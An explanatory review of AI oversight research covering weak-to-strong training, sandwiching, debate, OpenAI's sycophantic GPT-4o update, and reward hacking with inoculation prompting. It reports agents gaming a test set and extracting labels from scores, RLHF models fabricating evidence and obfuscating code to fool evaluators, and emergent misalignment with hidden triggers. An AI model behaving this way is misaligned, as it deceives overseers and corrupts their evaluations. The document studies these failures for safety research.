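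The team tried several other ways to make the student rely more on its own judgement. In one, the trained student relabelled the training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement. The team expects that many rounds would make the student drift towards whatever rule is most natural to it, even if that rule is unrelated to the task. In another, the team removed the 10% of weak labels that conflicted most with the student's internal representations, which generally worked worse than ordinary training.

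EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything these students know about the tasks. The students still scored below the ceiling model, but that model trained on many correct answers and could have learned new things from them. A PGR below 100% therefore doesn't necessarily mean the student is failing to use what it knows.

Results varied so much between datasets that the team thinks developers will need a separate check for each new use. Even if a model generalises as desired, someone has to verify that with a signal more reliable than the original human labels.

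### When the supervisor faces unfamiliar cases

In the OpenAI experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of cases it was trained on. When the cases are unfamiliar to the supervisor, such as the corrupted photographs that Jeon and colleagues used, the student can be less accurate than its supervisor.

Supervisors also differed more from one another on unfamiliar cases. Networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points had similar accuracy on familiar cases, while their accuracy varied more on unfamiliar ones. A student might therefore do better by working out which supervisor to trust.

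The RAVEN method uses several supervisors and gives each a weight. The student first trains only on cases where all the supervisors agree, with equal weights. Training then alternates between moving the student's predictions towards the weighted average of the supervisors' labels and changing the weights to bring that average closer to the student's predictions. Without the first stage, training might give more weight to whichever supervisor's labels happened to match the untrained student's predictions.

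The table gives accuracy on three image datasets. The supervisors had learned from other cameras, hospitals or periods than the ones they labelled.

| Images | One supervisor | Student of one supervisor | Student of three, equal weights | Student of three, RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, from new cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides, from new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
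| Satellite images, from a new period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 1.8% with one supervisor, 10.4% with several supervisors weighted equally and 16.1% with RAVEN. Jeon and colleagues describe the increase from 10.4% to 16.1% as a 55% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but most of the gap remains. The ceiling model was trained on correct labels for the new cameras, hospitals and periods, so part of the gap comes from its familiarity with them rather than from greater ability.

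RAVEN also helped when supervisors trained on judgements of helpfulness had to label replies for harmlessness. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate was 59.8% for the supervisor, 61.4% for an ordinary student, 64.0% for a student trained with RAVEN and 67.0% for the ceiling.

In most runs, the student gave the highest weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new cases, although it had no correct labels. This probably worked because the supervisors made different mistakes. Weighting can't remove a mistake that all the supervisors share, and the same is true with human labellers. The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this reproduces the variety of human annotators. In another test, each supervisor learned from data from different cameras, hospitals or periods. RAVEN reached 51.2% on average, while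 an ordinary student scored 46.3%, slightly below its supervisor's 47.4%.

### Using weak labels selectively

A student model may already be able to answer a question that its supervisor gets wrong. Training on the supervisor's label can then only do harm, so the developer would do better to leave it out.

Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead ask whether the student is likely to know the answer. (They are a different team from the one behind the film-review theorem.)

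The student first answers questions from ARC, the school-science dataset, and each answer is marked right or wrong. A classifier trained on these results estimates P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the student knows the answer to a new question. When P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. If the weak label gives yes a probability of 0.4 and the labels of similar questions average 0.9, the adjusted label is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45.

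The main comparison used two Qwen models, with 1.8 billion parameters for the supervisor and 14 billion for the student. The figures are PGR.

| Training | Science questions (SciQ) | Reading, yes or no (BoolQ) | Reading with common sense (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.8% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| Confidence loss | 59.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |
| Extra ARC training, no selection | 64.4% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
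| Selective | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% |

The third row shows a control in which the student learned to estimate P(IK) but still trained on every weak label. The control produced about three quarters of the selective method's gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the correct ARC answers used to teach the student to estimate P(IK), and less from choosing between labels.

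The method also depends on P(IK) being reliable for new kinds of question, because if P(IK) is wrongly high, the student's mistakes would replace its supervisor's labels. Lang and colleagues measured how often the classifier gave a higher P(IK) to a random question that the student could answer than to one that it couldn't. Guessing would score 50%. After training on ARC, the classifier scored 89% on SciQ and about 80% on the two reading tasks, but 64% on a harder common-sense task and 48% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Training on GSM8K itself raised the score on those problems to 69%. The researchers see some generalisation in these results, but the classifier trained on ARC did no better than chance on mathematics.

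Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured confident mistakes of this kind on pairs of replies that people had compared for safety or helpfulness. Among the pairs where the student chose the wrong reply, they counted how often it gave the right reply a probability below 0.25 while the supervisor was unsure, with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The paper calls this "blind-spot deception", although the measure covers only confidence, not intent.

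The share of such errors was below 8% in six of the eight combinations of dataset and training method, but 16% in one and 46% in another. Both high figures came from students trained with reinforcement learning on the weak labels. Across the eight combinations, the share rose with the spread of the student's confidence scores (rank correlation 0.93). Part of this correlation follows from the definition, since a student whose probabilities all stay near one half can't make a confident mistake. Osooli and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, but it gives a reason to examine the cases where a student overrules an uncertain supervisor as well as the student's average accuracy.

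### Automated research at Anthropic

PGR gives each method a single score, so a program can search for methods that raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this search to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters using labels from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion. They proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum.

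The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined running time and a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could invent new methods and had far more working time. Giving each agent a different research direction also helped. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own labels.

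One of the agents' methods reached 0.93. It starts with contrast-consistent search on the student's activations and gives more weight to weak labels that agree with the result. It then adjusts the student to be confident and to stay consistent when the two replies are swapped. If the student gives reply A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, it should give B a 10% chance when B comes first. A student that always prefers the first reply would score zero for consistency. Finally, the method combines the predictions of 16 students.

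Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is for each kind of case and combines its label with the student's initial opinion. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, the supervisor chooses B, and the supervisor is right about 60% of such cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73.

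The new label still favours A. If the supervisor were right in 90% of such cases, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the label would favour B. The method then trains the student on the new labels, re-estimates the supervisor's reliability from the student's improved predictions, and repeats.

The score of 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents could submit predictions on the test set as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. If 100 versions of a method all had a true PGR of 0.50, and chance shifted each measured score by about 0.05, the best score would be about 0.63 on average. In an extreme case, one agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score highest and used it to train the next generation.

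Agents also worked out correct labels from the scores. If a test has 1,000 cases and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 percentage points, changing one prediction from wrong to right raises PGR by 0.005, so an agent can change a single prediction and see from the new score which answer is correct. The agents did this for the five cases they were least certain about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

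The researchers had also prepared two other tasks for the student, judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging computer programs. The agents found ways to do both tasks without using either model's knowledge. They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and they wrote and ran tests to see which programs worked. Some of these shortcuts still worked on test cases from a different distribution, so that kind of transfer test would not have exposed them.

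Wen and colleagues therefore kept these two tasks to check methods the agents had developed on chat replies. They allowed changes to a method's settings but not to the method itself. The agents' best method worked on both tasks. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the student's opinions from before training, which were much less accurate for code. The best method's success is evidence that its high score didn't come only from luck or leaked labels, though it doesn't confirm the figure of 0.97.

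The team also tried the Bayesian method at full scale, using Claude Sonnet 4, a set of preferences about helpful replies, and Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The model's initial opinions about the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those opinions badly, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B and never let the model reason before it answered.

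## Experiments with people who know less than the model

An experiment in which a small model supervises a larger one leaves out the mistakes typical of people. To include them, researchers need questions that are too hard for the human supervisors but that someone else can score.

### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed an experimental design called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then supervises the model and tries to reproduce the judgements that the more capable group would make. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions. People who can't program then try to train it equally well by some other process.

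Her original example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model trained on far more medical text than most people ever read. When someone described an illness, though, it tended to reply as a random internet user might. The model seemed to have the relevant knowledge, and the difficulty was for people without that knowledge to get the model to use it.

The experts only score the result. In a comment on her post, Cotra agrees that training should not use their data, since otherwise a good result might come from the experts' labels. She expects the non-experts to need help, such as models that explain technical terms or summarise papers, or a way to split a hard problem among many people.

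One reader of the post replied that businesses have faced this problem for centuries. When a firm's owner needs a contract, only she knows what she wants from it and only her lawyer knows the law. The reader expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would get a much better contract than the two of them would together. In her comment about the experts' data, Cotra had already acknowledged that sandwiching might be hard without new ideas, but she thought that attempting it could help produce them.

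### A first trial with a chat assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

One task used exam questions from MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes to read and answer. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

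| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, combined by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individual participants using the model closed about 55% of the gap between unaided participants and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. They did better than the model alone, so they weren't just accepting its answers. Their notes describe how they checked it. On MMLU they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, and some asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether its answers were consistent. On QuALITY they asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

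The trial was small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant on each task. These two people scored 84% and 89% without help, so they already knew more than the model. The design requires people who know less, but excluding them makes it harder to see when assistance doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible on a task beyond human ability. This probably taught them little, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the work to the second.

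The participants' confidence is a greater concern for anyone training on such labels. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions and was wrong on about 16 of those. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to check it.

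### Training a model for approval

The assistant in that trial was not being trained to win the participants' approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of rewarding approval during training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared models with 7 billion parameters before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after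 RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the story model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website whose users compare chatbots' replies. For programs, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

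| Training reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. In the first setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They seemed to try at least as hard after RLHF, since they still used the full three minutes on the stories, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

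After RLHF, the story model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The program-writing model produced tangled code, which led evaluators to rely on tests instead of reading it. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3%, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

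The programming result illustrates how errors in the labels can shape what a model learns. Someone who tries only a few simple inputs will approve a program that handles those but fails on difficult ones. The reward rule made the same systematic error, so RLHF reinforced these faulty programs along with correct ones. The faulty programs also often passed the evaluators' own tests, which were not part of the training. The model had become better at satisfying simple tests in general.

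Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for being correct, for example by rewarding a program only if it passed every official test. The models' outputs became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with flawed rewards. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to matter more than reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect may come from mistakes in the training set-up. They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens (word fragments). A check with GPT-4o suggested that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. As a result, the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward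 model couldn't have recognised it, so training could reward little except a persuasive style.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general preferences setting, one of the three, with a newer language model that could reason before answering. When they gave both models the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened stories, the newer model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Part of the original result must therefore have depended on the older model or on how it answered.

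The original team replied in the forum version of the critique that shortened inputs are common when computing power is limited, and that withholding the story simulates evaluators who have no time to check a long article. The critics object that the paper mentions neither choice.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and its finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these trained models still stands. Their critique raises doubts about how often ordinary RLHF would produce such models. On the stories, the reward carried so little information about the truth that we can learn little from the result about labellers who are right most of the time.

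The programming result is stronger evidence because the reward depended partly on correctness. However, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs. The critics would still be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. But the reward came from a rule that imitated evaluators, so the model never trained on people's actual verdicts.

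### Model-written critiques

Evaluators who miss errors for lack of time or knowledge might do better if another model pointed the errors out, since checking a reported bug is usually easier than finding one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train language models to critique code. On code with errors that language models had made in ordinary use, the model's critique was preferred to a human one in 63% of comparisons. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

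The bug counts are better evidence than the 63% figure, because a critique can sound thorough and still be wrong. The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a labeller to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". Most of the tasks in that data didn't involve code, so the critics' training had carried over to unfamiliar cases.

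In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike described a way to measure how much an assistant helps people find flaws in an answer when no expert is available. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a real answer, so they know where it is. They then randomly show people either the original or the altered version, with or without an assistant, and record whether those people find the flaw.

Leike's team had used a version of this method on summaries. People who saw model-written critiques found more flaws in summaries written by a model, summaries written by people, and summaries in which people had planted a flaw, though Leike called the effect fairly subtle. Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones, since people tend to plant flaws that are easy to find. An assistant might detect that someone has altered the text without understanding what is wrong with it.

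### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two copies of a model argue over an answer and a person judges which is right. Training rewards each copy for convincing the judge. Bowman and colleagues point out that the copy defending a wrong answer has an incentive to mislead. Its opponent, however, has the same abilities and an incentive to expose it. The method works if false claims are easier to refute than to defend in front of that judge.

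Trials of debate with human judges have had mixed results. Parrish et al. (2022) concluded that two-turn debates don't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael et al. (2023) and Khan et al. (2024) reported that debate did help judges answer questions about QuALITY stories they couldn't read in full. Khan et al. told their judges to do their best, with no time limit. Wen et al. note that most studies of assistance for evaluators haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

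The most recent human study supports debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results for human judges and weaker AI judges. If this result holds up, weak models are poor substitutes for people in research on debate, and experiments that use them may underestimate the method.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to model judges. Its judge gives a separate verdict on each debater and can declare both wrong, for instance when two programs for the same problem both fail. The two papers may therefore reach different conclusions partly because their judges have different tasks.

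### Experts and participants

All these trials need a source of correct answers. Leike considers sandwiching a good test but notes that it covers only tasks with experts whom the researchers can trust. It can show that a method helps non-experts with law or programming, but not that the method would help experts with questions that are beyond everyone.

Cotra thinks that if one method lets less capable people match more capable ones in several unrelated fields, without relying on anyone else's expertise, it has a good chance of working where nobody is more capable than the model. This is itself an extrapolation from fields with experts to fields without them.

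In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh Radhakrishnan suggests choosing test fields that resemble the field of interest, rather than easier ones. Some fields where people can check a model's work may be as hard as fields where they can't. His example is designing secure cryptography, where people may have learned to judge good work simply because they have spent longer on it than on AI safety. A developer could train and test a model on cryptography, then use it in the field of interest. Radhakrishnan adds that the model might be able to tell the two fields apart and behave well only in the one people can check.

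The participants may also differ from the people who supply training labels. Wen and colleagues gave candidates a trial round and kept 35 of 45 for the stories and 10 of 20 for the programs, removing those who were careless or simply agreed with the model. Preference data often comes from anonymous volunteers, who may spend about a minute on a comparison and earn nothing for getting it right. These volunteers would probably miss more errors than the participants did. A company could instead hire specialists and give them hours rather than minutes, but these studies don't show how much that would help.

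### Strengthening the supervisor or generalising beyond it

Chat assistants, critiques and debate are forms of *scalable oversight*, which is meant to keep supervision reliable as models become more capable than their supervisors. In the notation of the first section, the goal is to bring the labeller's verdict h(x) closer to the truth y(x). In work on weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers instead leave h unchanged and try to train a model whose verdicts are closer to y than h is.

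Radhakrishnan argues that researchers should treat the two as one field and compare them on the same sandwiching tests. In one of his combined methods, a person asks a model to criticise two answers, then chooses between them and states how confident she is. The reward model trains only on her confident choices. This could be risky, because in Bowman and colleagues' experiments assistance also made people confident in some wrong answers.

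Leike lists several other combinations in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. A developer could collect human verdicts on debates, then use weak-to-strong methods to train a strong model to judge new debates. The developer could also use oversight for tasks that people can check with assistance, and generalisation for tasks where labels are very scarce or checking is no easier than doing the task.

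Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation can also be used to test each other. A developer could train a model with scalable oversight, then score it with a reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods. Or the developer could train the model with such a reward model and have people with AI assistants search its behaviour for faults. Leike notes that his team had not yet studied how well a reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods holds up under optimisation. Gao and colleagues' experiments give reason for concern, because their reward models failed under heavy optimisation even with correct labels.

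Leike also roughly estimates how much each approach might contribute. He considers a model with up to 10,000 times the effective pre-training compute of a human-level one, or four factors of ten. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one factor, and the fact that judging is easier than doing might cover one or two more, leaving one or two for scalable oversight or other techniques. He calls the figure of four an educated guess with sizeable error bars, and the calculation assumes that the contributions can be added together.

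### The leap of faith and the reply to it

Leike objects to relying on generalisation mainly because of tasks that nobody can evaluate. A developer may have plenty of evidence that a method works elsewhere, and may be able to check a few cases at enormous expense, but has to trust that it works on the rest. This is the "leap of faith" mentioned in the first section, and he says he is not a fan of it. A very capable model would probably be able to tell when people couldn't check its work, so if it had aims of its own, it would be most likely to turn against people on these tasks.

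Leike replies that people can test whether a model's claims are consistent with each other even when they can't test any single claim. A developer can ask the same question in different ways, in conversations that share no information. The developer can also compare the model's solution to a whole task with its separate solutions to the parts, or compare its claims with those of a copy trained on human labels by weak-to-strong methods. Evidence from the model's internal workings is a further check. A model that passes all of these checks is either truthful or, in Leike's words, "an incredibly consistent liar", and with each added check a model needs more ability to lie this consistently.

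The strength of this argument depends on how independent the checks are. If ten independent checks each expose 30% of false claims, only about 3% (0.7¹⁰) of false claims pass them all. But if a fifth of false claims are undetectable by any check, and each check independently exposes 30% of the rest, about 22% pass, and adding more checks can't bring the figure below 20%.

A human simulator could plausibly produce such shared blind spots, because a person's false beliefs can agree with one another. It could therefore pass many consistency tests without any intention to deceive. Checks on internal workings might catch it, but they may not be reliable. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe that had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, and it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model.

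Radhakrishnan describes a harsher test for models that might deceive on purpose. One team trains copies of the model to undermine a supervision method, and the team that designed the method must show that it still works on those copies. He thinks the test may be unfair to weak-to-strong methods that examine a model's internals, because the attacking team can reshape those internals more freely than a deceptive model could. He doesn't see how developers could become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on a deceptive model, though he doesn't think this rules out the approach.

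## Deployed assistants and production training

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the labels and usually knew the correct answers. Companies that train assistants for the public rely on real users' judgements of answers to their own questions, so these assistants' failures show which problems occur in practice. The causes are harder to establish, because a company often changes several things at once and seldom keeps a version that differs in only one of them. For much of what people ask, it also has no ground truth to compare with their ratings. Even a proper comparison may be inconclusive. In Anthropic's production trial of a weak-to-strong method, for example, the small gain could have been due to chance.

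### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and testing in more detail.

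OpenAI trains its assistants with several reward signals at once, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

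Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a problem. Suppose training rewards a weighted average of a primary score and a user rating. In this invented example, a frank reply has a primary score of 1.0 and a user rating of 0.2, while a flattering reply has 0.4 and 0.7.

| Weight of the primary score | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
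| 40% | 0.52 | 0.58 |

If two changes each take ten points off the primary score's weight, training still favours the frank reply after either change alone, but favours the flattering reply after both. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights or the effect of each change, so we can't tell from them how much the new signal contributed.

Before launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. The small number of people who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions among real users, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the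 wrong decision.

The A/B test had a comparison group, but OpenAI says such tests rely on measures like thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These are similar to the feedback the update added to training, so a learned bias, in this case towards agreeable answers, can look like an improvement on such a test, as it can on the held-out test in the worked example.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

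Which of the three tasks the model failed depends on what users thought of the sycophantic replies. If they rated the replies highly, the model predicted their judgements correctly but failed to improve on the labels. The A/B test and OpenAI's remark that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses both fit this explanation. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour, provides a standard other than the ratings, and it explicitly discourages sycophancy.

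Extrapolation may also have failed. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one reply, and OpenAI says it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone might enjoy praise in one conversation and be tired of it after a week. People were also asking for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and feedback on ordinary requests may have been a poor guide to what would help people seeking that advice. Or training may have made the model more agreeable than users liked, as in the over-optimisation curves.

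Ratings from before and after the launch could help distinguish between these explanations. If people kept rating sycophantic replies highly, the labels were misleading. If the ratings fell, the reward had stopped predicting how users would rate replies. OpenAI monitored user feedback that weekend but published no figures.

The company has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some models, an early trial with volunteers.

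### Reward hacking in production training

Programs that check a model's work can give flawed rewards, just as user ratings can. The model may find a way to pass the check without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. The reward then contains a systematic error, because it marks a certain kind of failure as a success. A model can learn that error like any other, and may learn something broader from it.

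Models trained on deliberately bad examples of one task can behave badly in others, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained to write insecure code that nobody had asked for also lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis. In one case, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the questions contained cues from the coding task.

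The training examples fit both a narrow rule, such as "write insecure code", and a wide one, such as "act against the user's interests". The models also behaved badly in cases that had nothing to do with code, which is consistent with the wide rule.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking in a production reinforcement-learning setting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that had learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave them ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but on some *agentic* tests, where the model carries out a task by taking actions, up to 70% of it remained. (That is a share of the original effect. If a model had misbehaved in 20% of such tests, for example, 70% remaining would mean 14%.)

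The bad behaviour had spread beyond the tasks where the model learned it, but safety training corrected it mainly in cases like those the training covered. A developer who tested the corrected model only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was solved.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can try to improve a flawed reward, but they may not know where its flaws are or be able to afford better supervision. *Inoculation prompting* changes the request instead. Suppose a training example pairs a request x with a response that cheats. The response is wrong for x but correct for a modified request, x′, that asks for cheating. The developer trains the model on x′ with the original response, then uses ordinary requests after training. The developer hopes the model learns to cheat when told to and is less likely to cheat otherwise.

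In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in four settings. In each, they trained a small language model on examples that taught something useful along with an unwanted habit.

| Unwanted habit in the examples | Instruction added during training | Result under ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the visible test but doesn't solve the problem | Write such code | More correct programs and less cheating |
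| Higher ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | Rate those reviews higher | The best instruction restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Agreeing with the user's answer to a mathematics problem | The user's answer is correct | Usually less agreement with wrong answers, often with slightly lower accuracy on the trained task |
| Abusive but persuasive replies | Write an abusive reply | Less abuse with four of the five instructions than with a warning given only at test time |

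The third setting is relevant to the GPT-4o episode. Its training data contained no mistakes. The user's answer was always right, so "agree with the user" and "agree if the answer is right" fitted the examples equally well. Adding a statement that the user was right gave the model a reason to agree, and that reason would be absent later.

Wichers and colleagues also tried instructions unrelated to the unwanted habit, such as "Answer in English". These worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. On examples without the unwanted habit, inoculation caused no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, though it made one model worse at following instructions.

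Small changes in an instruction's wording can make a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The researchers suggest testing instructions on the untrained model and choosing the one that most strongly produces the unwanted habit. In four of five cases, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it later worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the untrained model didn't follow any of the instructions, so the method failed. According to a blog post about the study on Anthropic's website, the correlation is noisy and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

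These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. For reinforcement learning, the main evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

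A model that has learned to misbehave under one instruction may also misbehave under a similar one. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. They then asked the model unrelated questions. When they used the same system prompt again, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training responses, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

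The triggers can be hard to predict. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 trained without inoculation adopted the persona of Adolf Hitler in 31% of its replies to a question about its name. Inoculation mostly prevented this when there was no system prompt. But the persona appeared almost every time under the inoculation prompt used in training, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and often under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt had far fewer triggers.

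Bad examples can also leave hidden triggers when developers don't use inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned in standard tests, but 22.3% were when it was asked to write its answers as a piece of code. A developer who didn't know about the insecure code would have little reason to test answers written as code.

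These results don't contradict Anthropic's 75% to 90%, because the two teams measured different things. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the training instruction. They also trained the models on the models' own responses, including the reasoning, and both features seem to reduce misalignment. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training data lowered misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1% under the original prompt. Most of that drop also occurred when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the empty markers around it, which is hard to explain. Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale supervised training and did not test reinforcement learning.

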